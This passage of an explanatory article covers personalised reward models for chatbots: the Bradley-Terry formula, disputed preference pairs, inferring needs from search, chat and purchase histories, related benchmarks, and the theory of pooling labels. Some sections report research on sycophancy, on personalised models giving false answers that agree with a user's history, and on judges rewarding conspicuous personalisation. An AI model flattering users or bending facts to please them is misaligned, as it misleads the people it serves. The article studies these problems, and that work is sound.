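# Personalised reward models: how a person's preference data changes which answer counts as good

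## Preference labels, reward models and what "personalised" adds

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, higher for a better answer. Chatbot developers need one because much of what people ask has no answer key. A script can check a sum, but not whether an explanation is clear or advice is useful. So developers collect preference labels, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt a person or a model judged to be better. They train the reward model to reproduce those judgements. It then scores answers in place of the judges while the developers train the policy model, the language model that writes the answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

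An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever asked the question, but a personalised reward model's score also depends on the person.

### From two answers to a score

Nathan Lambert gives a typical pair in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator, a person who gives preference labels, picks the first answer. The record now holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the response to a single bit before training. The label is only relative. Lambert points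 out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that both answers in a pair may be right, or both wrong, and the reward model can still learn from the choice.

To get from choices to scores, most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. Write x for the prompt, A and B for the answers, and r(x, A) for the score of answer A. Then

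$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers A to B. The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the formula predicts that A wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Under this formula, a reward model's score for a single answer has no meaning without another score to compare it to.

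Developers start with a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number at the end of the answer. For each label, they compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the chosen answer. In the case above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss over all the labels, usually in a single pass because further passes tend to overfit. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. It worked in early RLHF and has remained in use.

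The simplest way to use the finished reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy model unchanged. The policy model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling adds a training step, in which developers draw perhaps ten to thirty answers per prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the policy model on them. Full reinforcement learning directly adjusts the policy model's weights to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. All three methods push the output towards whichever answers the reward model ranks highest.

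The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs held back from training in which the model gives the higher score to the answer labelled as preferred. Guessing gets 50%. The measure is quick and convenient, but Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes it as "a proxy for a proxy", since developers want good answers from the policy model and pairwise accuracy only measures how well the reward model sorts pairs.

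### One question, two people

Few people would dispute the label on the sky pair. Suppose, though, that Ruth and Karl both ask "What should I know about electric cars?" Ruth wants to read about the cars' effect on the environment, written as a narrative, while Karl wants to read about performance in short bullets. *Bespoke* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for chatbots that search the web, illustrates personalisation with the same contrast between two users who send the same query.

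Suppose Ruth and Karl compare two answers to the same prompt. Answer A describes a battery's life from the mine to the scrapyard in five paragraphs. Answer B has six bullet points on topics such as acceleration, range and charging time. Ruth prefers A and Karl prefers B. Both answers may be accurate and well written, and neither person has made a mistake, yet the dataset now holds two records with the same prompt and answers but opposite labels. We will call A and B a disputed pair.

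No single score can fit both records, because r(x, A) cannot be both higher and lower than r(x, B). A pooled reward model, trained on everyone's labels with no information about who gave them, can therefore reach at most 50% pairwise accuracy on these two labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes such a model as averaging the conflicting signals and satisfying neither user.

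The repair is to keep a piece of information that developers usually throw away. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, write each label as a prompt, a preferred answer, a rejected answer and the identity u of the person who chose. Standard practice merges the labels, by majority vote for example, and drops u. Personalised reward modelling puts u into the score:

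$$P(A \succ B \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,u) - r(x,B,u)\big)$$

With some invented scores, the electric-car pair then comes out like this:

| Reward model | Score of A (narrative, environment) | Score of B (bullets, performance) | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Personalised, u = Ruth | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Personalised, u = Karl | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |

The scale still has no fixed zero, and each person's scores now have a separate arbitrary zero. Adding 10 to all of Ruth's scores would change no prediction about her, so her 2 and Karl's 2 are not comparable. A personalised reward model fitted in this way can rank answers for Ruth, but its scores can't be used to tell whether the chatbot serves her better than it serves Karl.

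In practice, u can be an account number, a handful of the person's earlier choices or a written profile, and designs differ considerably in how they use it. It can also stand for a type of person, as in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which uses the same equation with one reward function per human type. Ruth and Karl would both choose the Rayleigh answer about the sky, so a reward model that serves them both still has to represent common preferences along with diverging ones, as *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) puts it.

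### What may differ between people, and what may not

Ruth and Karl differ both on what the answer should cover (the environment or performance) and on how it should be presented (in prose or in bullets), and these two differences are easy to confuse. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) divides personalisation in the same way, into content (the "what") and presentation (the "how", which includes style, formatting and length).

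Ruth's label records that she picked A over B, but not why. Perhaps she cares about the environment, or perhaps she dislikes bullets. Both explanations fit the label, but the difference matters when she asks about something else. If she asks how to file a tax return, the first explanation doesn't help predict which answer she will prefer, while the second predicts that she will prefer prose. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. It is serious in their setting because a method often has only 5 to 15 labelled pairs per person to work from. A third answer on the environmental effects, written in bullets, would help to separate the explanations, but ordinary preference data rarely contains such a comparison.

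A person's values can matter even when coverage and presentation are the same. If Ruth's sister also wants the environmental story in prose, an answer that weighs the carbon saved against the damage around the mines and favours the car may still please one sister and annoy the other, because they rank those harms differently. Ryan and colleagues count values as part of content, but this section separates them because a reward model could predict a person's favourite topics and formats correctly and still misjudge which conclusion she would accept.

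In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often annotators disagreed in two datasets where several people had judged each pair of answers. They counted pairs that annotators ordered differently, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed in this way. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Format accounted for 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one valid reading for 20% and 22%. For example, given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described a database and the other acted like one. Disputes over safety, such as whether to list acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet, made up 16% of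 the MultiPref sample and did not appear in the HelpSteer2 sample.

Presentation outweighs coverage in these figures, but the comparison probably understates how much coverage matters, because the prompts came mostly from other people's conversations. An annotator who never meant to buy an electric car still has a preference about bullet points, but has no particular need to know about towing.

Zhang and colleagues traced the disagreement to hallucinations or other faults in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Annotators can miss such faults or weigh them differently, but that is no reason to personalise. Suppose a car goes 400 kilometres on a charge under a given test. Karl may want that figure near the top of the answer and Ruth may not want it at all, but a reward model should not prefer an answer that gives 500 for Karl because he likes the make.

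OpenAI (2025) states a version of this rule in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave: on objective questions, the factual part of an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question. The rule is strictly about phrasing, but one example in the same document depends on who the user is. A user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", which could mean any of several teams. If the chatbot's memory records that the user supports the San Francisco Giants, it may assume the user means that team and list its roster. Without such a memory, the same guess counts as a violation. The chatbot may use what it knows about a user to choose which facts to give, but it should not alter those facts.

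*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalised language models sometimes give false answers to factual questions that agree with the user's history. The Bradley-Terry formula does not prevent this. If Karl picks the answer with the inflated range, training treats that label the same way as one that reflects his liking for bullets, and telling the two apart requires an outside check on facts.

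### Whose label, and whose prompt

So far Ruth and Karl have labelled answers to their own question, but much preference data comes from people other than the user. According to Lambert, professional workforces generate the datasets behind the most popular language models, though companies also collect votes from users inside their products. If a hired annotator labels the electric-car pair, the label records that annotator's taste, or a guess at what a typical customer would like. Attaching the annotator's identity to the label does not fix this, because the reward model is then personalised to somebody who will never receive the answers.

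Who judges the answers seems to affect the labels considerably. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three datasets: one in which crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request, one in which real users voted on a public site, and one with annotators from five countries. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points for the crowdworkers, 8.6 for the voting users and 1.5 for the five-country annotators. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the voting users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so the annotator's role cannot explain all of these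 gaps.

For personalisation, there is a strong case for having users label the answers to their own prompts, because a person is the best judge of whether an answer suits her. Kim and colleagues built their benchmark this way, with 30 people who wrote their own queries and judged the replies. But Lambert lists whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers as an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman. The practice could encourage sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with a user at the expense of the truth, because a person may be a poor judge of whether it is right to agree with her.

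A personalised reward model scores answers for a particular person, wherever the answers came from, and developers can use it to train the policy model or to choose among its outputs. Many products instead put a profile in the chatbot's prompt, such as "Karl likes short answers and fast cars". This changes what the policy model writes for Karl, but it doesn't produce a score, so it doesn't measure whether he is better off.

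Three studies of profiles given to the model that writes the answer are a reason to worry about personalisation in general, but they leave open how well a personalised reward model judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile directly before the query raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout. However, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that on exam questions with a known answer, eight of nine models endorsed users' wrong beliefs about as often with personalisation as without. The results may be compatible, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote their prompts to invite agreement and included moral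 claims and users' beliefs about themselves.

A personalised reward model and a personalised chatbot can look alike because both can have a description of the user in their prompt. Ryan and colleagues have a language model write a short persona from a user's past choices, then put it in the prompt of a second model, which reads two answers and picks the one it predicts this user would prefer. The second model is a personalised reward model because it compares answers on behalf of a particular user, and the researchers can check its picks against that user's own labels. If they put the same persona in a chatbot's prompt, the chatbot would write an answer for the user instead of ranking existing ones.

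## How a person's history changes what a good answer must contain

Ruth and Karl asked the same question about electric cars, and neither said what they wanted from the answer. A chatbot could ask them, but developers more often try to work it out from the user history, the record of what each person has searched for, read, watched, bought or asked before.

A developer's software turns that record into a preference label in several steps. Suppose Ruth has read six articles about cobalt mining. The software infers that she wants to know where the metals in the batteries come from. It then turns this need into a requirement, such as "the answer must cover the mining of battery metals". Answer A, which begins at the mine, meets the requirement, and answer B, the bullet points on performance, doesn't, so the software labels A as the better answer for Ruth.

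Suppose Ruth also bought a charging cable last month as a present for her brother. The software infers that she already owns an electric car, and adds a requirement to leave out advice on choosing one. An answer that meets this requirement will be worse for her. But the resulting label doesn't show that the inference was wrong, and a reward model trained on it will learn the mistake.

### Searches and chats

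A search history is a fairly direct record of what someone wanted to find out, and the wording of the searches can hint at how much they already knew. The history is a poorer guide to why they wanted to know, or whether they still do. Someone who looked up the symptoms of diabetes may be worried about a parent, and someone who compared mortgages in March may have bought a house in April.

Chat logs have the same weakness. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model list the lasting attributes of real chatbot users, such as "user is a Java developer", from their past conversations. The list included "is learning French" for one user because of a single translation request, and five years of marketing experience for another because of a made-up cover letter. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 sort the attributes that hired annotators had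 found doubtful, and it classed 54% as overgeneralisations like these, which treat one piece of narrow evidence as a stable trait. Annotators found fault with attributes from real conversations more often, by 22 percentage points, than with those from the synthetic conversations that many benchmarks use.

Bespoke, the benchmark behind the electric-car example, is unusually useful here because the people who supplied the histories also said what they wanted from an answer. Kim and colleagues gave 30 people new Google accounts to use for three weeks, both for their ordinary searches and for conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. This produced 2,153 search sessions and 717 chat sessions, though the number varied widely between people. One person had 238 search sessions and another had 6. Each person then wrote five short queries, making 150 in all, and a longer statement of the need behind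 each one, including their background and the points they wanted the answer to cover.

Two participants asked how the spread of social media had affected people's lives. One worked in AI research and wanted to know about social media in the age of AI. The answer that satisfied this person explained recommender systems, generative AI and machine translation. The other worked in media production and asked about family relationships and new professions, so the ideal answer covered family group chats and people who make a living as influencers. An answer should therefore explain how recommender systems rank posts if it is for the first person, but that explanation would be a digression for the second.

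The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write several answers to each query, one for the participant's stated need and the rest for other needs the model guessed the query might express. The participant then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for fit to the stated need, depth, tone and style of explanation, and wrote comments. One participant asked what digital literacy is and why it matters. The stated need included a definition, the component skills, examples, synonyms and antonyms, and how the concept had changed over time. An answer that covered most of this but left out the synonyms and antonyms got 4 for fit. Another, which focused on the digital divide, got 2, with the comment "I wasn't asking about the digital literacy gap." Both answers were on topic, and an annotator who saw only the question could reasonably have preferred the second.

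Kim and colleagues measured how much accuracy a judge loses when it sees only the question. They had GPT-5 score 300 answers and calculated the correlation between its scores and the askers' own. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell exactly together.

| What GPT-5 received besides the question and the answer | Correlation with the askers' scores |
|---|---|
| General definitions of the four criteria | 0.46 |
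| The stated need, the asker's scores on other answers to the query, and a rubric made from those scores | 0.81 |
| The same, with the asker's written comments as well | 0.85 |

Information about the person mattered most for content. With it, the correlation for fit to the need rose from 0.37 to 0.84, and the correlation for tone rose from 0.64 to 0.87. A judge who knows nothing about the asker can apparently guess fairly well whether the tone will suit them, but not whether the answer covers the right things.

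These correlations are encouraging for personalised reward models, but they don't test the hardest step, which is inferring a person's need from their searches. GPT-5 had the asker's own written description of the need. It also had the same person's marks for other answers to the same query, so the rise from 0.46 to 0.81 overstates how much knowing the need would help on its own.

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the histories by running six chatbots that search the web, with and without information from the asker's history. They also varied how they supplied that information. GPT-5 scored the answers on the four criteria. Each asker had produced an ideal answer by having Gemini revise a draft until it earned full marks. The researchers averaged GPT-5's scores with recall, the share of facts from the ideal answer that the chatbot's answer contained. These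 are the results for two of the six chatbots, on a scale up to 100.

| What the chatbot received about the asker | GPT-4o-search | o3-search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.6 | 55.9 |
| One fixed profile, used for every query | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| A profile written for the query from the whole history | 54.7 | 61.2 |
| The relevant sessions as raw text | 49.1 | 57.9 |
| A profile written for the query from the relevant sessions | 57.0 | 62.5 |

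Kim and colleagues write that no model scored above 60 in any setting, but in their table o3-search does so twice. A fixed profile helped very little. Most of the gain came from identifying which parts of the history were relevant to each query and stating them explicitly. Recall still stayed low, rising from 8% to 19% for GPT-4o-search and from 22% to 31% for o3-search. Some of this was a failure to find information rather than to understand the person, since the scores for fit and depth rose for every model when the researchers replaced the web searches with the right facts.

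We treat the size of these gains with some caution because GPT-5 rated the answers, rather than the people who asked the questions. GPT-5 had also written the profiles, so it may have rated answers higher for following its own description of the person.

### Reading and viewing

A content history shows which subjects a person spends time on, and often at what level. But reading and watching take less effort than typing a question, and platforms choose much of what people see. Someone may watch a video because it played next, or read a column to disagree with it.

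Even reading material that a person has deliberately chosen can mislead. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) recruited computer-science researchers to use a system that answers queries by reading scientific papers and writing a report. Before writing, the system proposed actions such as "Add a section on datasets", and the user ticked the ones they wanted. These actions are close to answer requirements, but have the advantage that the user can refuse them. Nineteen people made 8,103 such choices over five weeks.

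In a follow-up study, eighteen participants each wrote ten new queries, and GPT-4.1 proposed actions given different information about them. Participants accepted 82% of the proposals when the model had only the query. They accepted 68% when it also had papers they had picked to represent their interests, 74% when it also had rules they had written about their ideal system, and 86% when it also had their earlier choices of actions. The advantage of earlier choices over the query alone is modest, and the margins of error overlap, but the papers clearly made the proposals worse.

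Including a user's papers also made predictions less accurate when Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict which actions the user would choose. Random guessing would score about 0.50 and perfect prediction would score 1. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a sample of everyone's past choices, 0.68 with only that user's past choices, and 0.58 with that user's past choices and papers.

The participants' comments suggest why. Some of the rejected actions tied the query to the person's research field when they were asking about something else, or narrowed a question they wanted to keep broad. A paper someone has picked is evidence of an interest, but a given query may not be about that interest. The participants were a small group of computer scientists who picked their papers by hand, and a log of articles and videos might work better or worse.

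The papers a person reads can still add a good requirement for an answer. One participant's papers suggested an interest in benchmarks, but this was confirmed only when the participant chose actions generated from those papers, such as "Highlight benchmark evaluation". The participant had also liked actions that put models side by side in a table. GPT-4.1 combined these preferences and proposed comparing CLIP, a model that links images and text, with other benchmarked models of the same kind.

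### Purchases and bookings

Shopping records are useful because they show what people chose to pay for. They can also show facts that people rarely think to mention in a question, such as a shoe size, a usual budget or a flight tomorrow morning. Their main weakness is that the buyer may not be the user, as with Ruth's cable. A shared family account also mixes several people's purchases, so its history doesn't accurately describe any one of them. Past purchases can also mislead, since someone who has just bought a refrigerator probably doesn't need advice on choosing one.

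In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user's purchases and bookings change the answer to an ordinary request. At 06:42 the user asks about precautions for boarding a plane. The records show a domestic flight from Shanghai at 08:35, a can of sunscreen spray bought at the airport 24 minutes before the question, and a night in a children's-themed family room at an airport hotel. The rubric therefore includes telling the user to go through security at once, mentioning the size limit for sprays, and covering a child's identity papers and pushchair.

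The flight time is a fact, so an answer that ignored the hurry would be hard to call good. The child is a guess based on the family room, which may have been the last one available. In that case, the advice about pushchairs is a nuisance. A personalised reward model trained on labels from this rubric would treat both requirements as equally sound.

*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from real shoppers' logs on a platform where people watch videos and livestreams and can also buy things. It contains 5,648 cases in which someone searched for a product and bought one within 30 minutes, after at least two searches and ten views of products or media. Each case includes up to 60 days of earlier activity, with an average of 82 interactions with products and 105 with videos or livestreams. A model must pick the product the person bought from about 14 they had looked at.

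Each case also has two queries by the same person, a vague one such as "campus ootd" (short for "outfit of the day") and a later, specific one such as "oversized long-sleeve". Yang and colleagues tested models on each query, both without any history and with 60 records from the person's history, chosen to match the product category. The table gives the share of cases in which the bought product came first. The researchers trained UniSAR, a conventional product-search model, on such histories, whereas they gave GPT-5.2 the records in its prompt.

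| Query and history | GPT-5.2 | UniSAR |
|---|---|---|
| Vague query, no history | 23.8% | 14.1% |
| Vague query, 60 records | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| Specific query, no history | 33.4% | 18.3% |
| Specific query, 60 records | 37.4% | 29.2% |

Guessing would score about 7%. Using the person's history raised GPT-5.2's score by 2 to 4 percentage points, while using the person's own more specific query raised it by 10 to 12. The comparison somewhat favours the query, because people typed it after they had started browsing, and some may have been describing a product they had already found. Still, we think a developer who can get a user to say a little more should usually do that before using the user's purchase history.

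The history contained useful information, since it nearly doubled UniSAR's score on vague queries, but language models failed to extract much of it. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 use the history to rewrite the vague query before another model chose the product. This raised the score of the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 from 24.2% to 26.9%.

The task was hard because the wrong products were ones the shopper had seriously considered. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with random products, GPT-5.2 picked the right one 96% of the time on vague queries. High accuracy on easy alternatives is therefore almost no evidence that a model knows the person. Testing reward models on pairs in which one answer is obviously off-topic has the same problem.

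Purchases are imperfect preference labels, even if the bought item is treated as chosen and the other items as rejected. Yang and colleagues use purchases in roughly this way to mark models right or wrong, but they warn that the order in which the platform shows products, and what it has in stock, affect what people buy. If Karl buys a grey jacket because the blue one has sold out in his size, the log records a preference for grey. Such a record also compares two jackets, not two pieces of text, so it cannot directly train a reward model for answers.

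### Histories that cover several parts of life

Some products now draw on several kinds of record at once, as Google's Personal Intelligence does for Gemini. The LUNAR benchmark tests this with 150 synthetic users, whom Zhang, Tong and colleagues created from anonymised records on a commercial service platform. For each user, a language model expanded a real person's demographic details into a profile, planned twelve weeks of that person's life, and filled in individual purchases, trips and bookings, using real records as a guide. The researchers then deleted the real records. The synthetic users have 143,008 records in total, covering clothing, food, housing and transport. Each user has two questions about such things as hotels, trains and government services, and 188 of the 300 questions require records from at least two of the four areas.

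To build a rubric, a language model first writes a generic answer to the question, then identifies what information about the user would improve it. The researchers' software looks for records that supply this information, or creates them if necessary, and a model turns them into a rubric. GPT-5.1 then scores an answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a generic one, judging how much of the user's situation it covers and how far it reasons from that situation. A generic answer gets 2. An answer that mentions the user's records but gives advice that would suit anyone gets 3, and higher scores require advice that would change for a different user.

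Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested 19 models. Without any of a user's records, the average scores ran from 1.81 to 2.27. With all of them in the prompt, the scores ran from 1.81 for the smallest model, which gained nothing, to 3.90 for Gemini Flash. Every model did better when it received only the relevant records, and the best, Kimi-K2.6, reached 4.07.

In practice, nobody picks out the relevant records for a chatbot. When a search tool selected the 30 records most similar to the question, Kimi-K2.6 scored 3.15, compared with 3.83 when it read all the records. A memory system that first condensed the records into short facts did worse still, at 2.97. For questions that drew on several areas of life, supplying the relevant records from only one area cut Kimi-K2.6's score from 4.14 to 3.11. In the boarding example, this would mean knowing about the hotel but not the flight.

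These results show that models can use a mixed history, but they exaggerate how much a real user would gain. The scoring rules limit a generic answer to a 2, even if it is exactly what the person needs. Because the researchers' procedure finds or creates useful records for each question, the benchmark has few cases in which the model should ignore the history. Three annotators checked 40 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5.1's ranking about 77% of the time, but they were judging on behalf of a fictional person. Models with more personalised answers also tended to expose more private detail, as measured by a separate intrusiveness score, although Kimi-K2.6 did well on both measures.

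None of these studies trains a reward model on search, content and shopping histories together. The closest is *Large Language Models Empowered Personalized Web Agents* (2024), which describes a program that carries out tasks on websites for a user. The program retrieves the user's relevant past web behaviour, and its developers tuned it partly with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the comments in Bespoke could help train reward models for individual users, but leave this for future work.

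### Deciding what is relevant

Most of a person's history is irrelevant to most of their questions. Zhang, Liu and August tested how well models identify what is relevant. They paired attributes of real chatbot users with new prompts, 3,969 pairings in all, and asked three hired annotators and five language models whether each attribute should affect the answer in any way. Each annotator answered yes for about 20% of the attributes, compared with 40% to 60% for the models.

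The true proportion in everyday use is probably lower than 20%, because the researchers had already used a model to discard user-prompt pairs with fewer than two potentially relevant attributes. The models also agreed with one another more than the annotators did, averaging 0.60 compared with the annotators' 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement between models and annotators was only 0.30, so a developer who checks one model's judgement against another's could be too confident in it.

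One small model marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question, on the grounds that the explanation could refer to creative processes. Of the attributes that any of the five models selected, fewer than four in ten had also been selected by most of the annotators. Selecting irrelevant attributes could easily reverse a label. Suppose a model turns five of Ruth's attributes into requirements, but only two of them matter to her. One answer meets those two, and a second answer meets the other three. If the software just counts requirements, the second answer wins by three to two and is labelled as the one Ruth prefers, although it meets neither of the requirements that matter to her.

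Similarity to the prompt is a poor way to choose which parts of a person's history to use. Zhang, Liu and August found that selecting attributes whose words or meaning resembled the prompt did worse than asking a language model to choose. When Kim and colleagues searched a person's history in Bespoke using only the text of the query, they found very few of the sessions that GPT-5 had identified as useful. They did much better after a language model had described what kind of history to look for. For example, a past conversation in which the user asked for shorter explanations may affect how a question about a balanced diet should be answered, even though the two are not similar.

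Zhang, Liu and August trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the annotators' decisions, and the share of its selections that the annotators endorsed rose from 27% to 61%. However, the annotators were not the users, and only the user could say whether an attribute that looked irrelevant to a prompt really was irrelevant.

### Four ways to make the label

Given a requirement and a pair of answers, the most direct way to decide which answer is better is to ask the user. Ruth would notice at once that an answer assumed she owned an electric car. Kim et al. and Balepur et al. both use this method, which is one reason their datasets cover only a few dozen people. The earlier results on sycophancy suggest that users can also reward an answer for agreeing with them when they are wrong.

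The labels also go out of date. Balepur and colleagues asked 18 participants to choose again from the same proposed actions after five months. The new choices matched the old ones at 0.67, where chance is about 0.50. This is about as well as GPT-5 had predicted them from the person's history. Individuals ranged from 0.43 to 0.95. One participant first wanted a report on fall detection to begin with definitions to suit its audience, but later rejected the same action because they already knew what a fall was. Neither choice was a mistake, because the participant had a different reader in mind each time. A label that records who chose but not what they were trying to do can't represent that difference.

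Developers can instead give the history to another annotator, who judges on the user's behalf. This annotator has no personal reason to prefer an answer that flatters the user, and the developers can hire as many annotators as they can afford. But an annotator who sees the charging cable in Ruth's history will probably draw the same wrong conclusion as the software, and will tend to fill any gaps in the history with personal taste. In the last stage of their study, Zhang, Liu and August showed their three annotators a generic answer and one that a model had written using attributes the annotators had already agreed were relevant. In 54.6% of cases, the annotators rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one. The personalisation may have been poor, or strangers may not have been able to see its value to the user.

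The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33. Reward models trained on these ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3 with the human scores. This low correlation may be partly because the three annotators disagreed so much about what a fourth person would like that there was little for the models to learn.

Having a model judge answers against a rubric is far cheaper, and LUNAR does this for every answer, but the judgements can't be better than the rubric. In Bespoke, the rubric came from the asker's own scores. LaMP-QA, a benchmark built from StackExchange posts, takes its rubrics from the details that askers added to their questions. In LUNAR, a model inferred the rubric from records, so the rubric can assume without good evidence that the asker has a child or a car. Model judges also tend to reward visible personalisation. Zhang, Liu and August found that several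 open-weight models gave higher marks to answers that explicitly mentioned something about the user, such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while these mentions made almost no difference to the human annotators. All the model judges rated the personalised answers more highly than people did. A reward model trained on such labels could teach a chatbot to keep mentioning what it knows about the user, such as Ruth's cable.

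The remaining method is to generate both answers from the rubric. A model writes one answer that meets the rubric and another that misses it, so the label is known in advance. This gives developers as many labelled pairs as they want, with a known reason for each preference. The danger is that the two answers differ too clearly. Real answers usually meet some requirements and miss others, but a reward model trained on generated pairs may only have to spot a keyword. The answer meant to miss the rubric may also be vaguer or shorter, and the reward model can learn to detect that instead. If the rubric is wrong about Ruth, every pair generated from it will be wrong in the same way, and no one will have had a chance to object.

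Kim and colleagues used part of this method when they had Gemini write one answer for the asker's stated need and others for needs it had guessed. But they then had the asker score every answer, so the one written for the stated need could still score lower for being too long or too stiff, and one written for a guessed need could turn out to be useful.

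## Theory: what happens to labels and reward models when people disagree

Even if every label recorded exactly what someone wanted, developers would still have to decide how to handle conflicting labels. Most developers pool them, and the effect of pooling is easy to calculate for a single pair of answers.

Suppose 100 people compare the two electric-car answers. Sixty choose A, the narrative about the environment, and 40 choose B, the bullets on performance. A pooled reward model's average loss depends only on g, the score of A minus the score of B:

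$$L(g) = -0.6\,\ln \sigma(g) - 0.4\,\ln \sigma(-g)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6, which makes the gap g equal to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model has learned the 60:40 split correctly as a probability. But best-of-N returns the answer with the higher score, however small the gap, so all 100 people always get A, including the 40 who prefer the other answer.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same thing happens with any number of groups. The pooled model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the labels. The researchers also trained pooled reward models on labels from two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, accuracy was 67% for the first and 70% for the second. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the first and 42% for the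 second. Guessing would get 50%, so the model must have ranked many pairs the wrong way round for the minority.

### The most that personalisation can add

Let d be the share of test pairs that are disputed, and m the average share of people who side with the majority on those pairs. The best possible pooled model is right about every undisputed pair and right for a share m of the people on the rest:

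$$\text{pooled accuracy} \le (1-d) + dm = 1 - d(1-m)$$

If people disagree on 30% of pairs, and 60% of them choose the majority answer on each of those pairs, a single reward model shared by everyone can be at most 88% accurate. A perfect personalised reward model would be 100% accurate, so personalisation can add at most 12 percentage points. That maximum would rise to 15 points if the disputed pairs were evenly split, and fall to 3 if the majority were 90%.

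Mistakes in the labels shrink the possible gain from personalisation. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a model that would have scored *a* now scores 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*). The perfect personalised model drops to 90% and the best pooled model to 80.4%, a gap of 9.6 points.

These figures assume that each person has a definite preference on every pair, that flips are equally common for everyone and every pair, and that the test labels come from the population the pooled model learned from. They also assume that the prompt doesn't reveal what the person prefers. If Karl writes "in bullets, please", even a pooled model can use that request. The comparison is with the best possible pooled model, and a real one makes other mistakes. A personalised model might correct some of these, or add new ones because it has few labels per person, so a measured gain can exceed 12 points or be negative.

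The loss can be larger than the 12-point average for some people. If the same 40% of people are in the minority on every disputed pair, the pooled model scores 100% for the majority and 70% for the minority.

The value of d is hard to determine in practice. The 39% that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in MultiPref is only a rough guide, because few people judged each pair and some disputes came from factual errors.

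### Hidden context and the Borda count

With three or more answers, a pooled reward model may not side with the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute this to hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are who the annotator was and which instructions they followed. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

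Suppose we add answer C, a vaguer version of B's bullets on performance. Sixty people rank the answers A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

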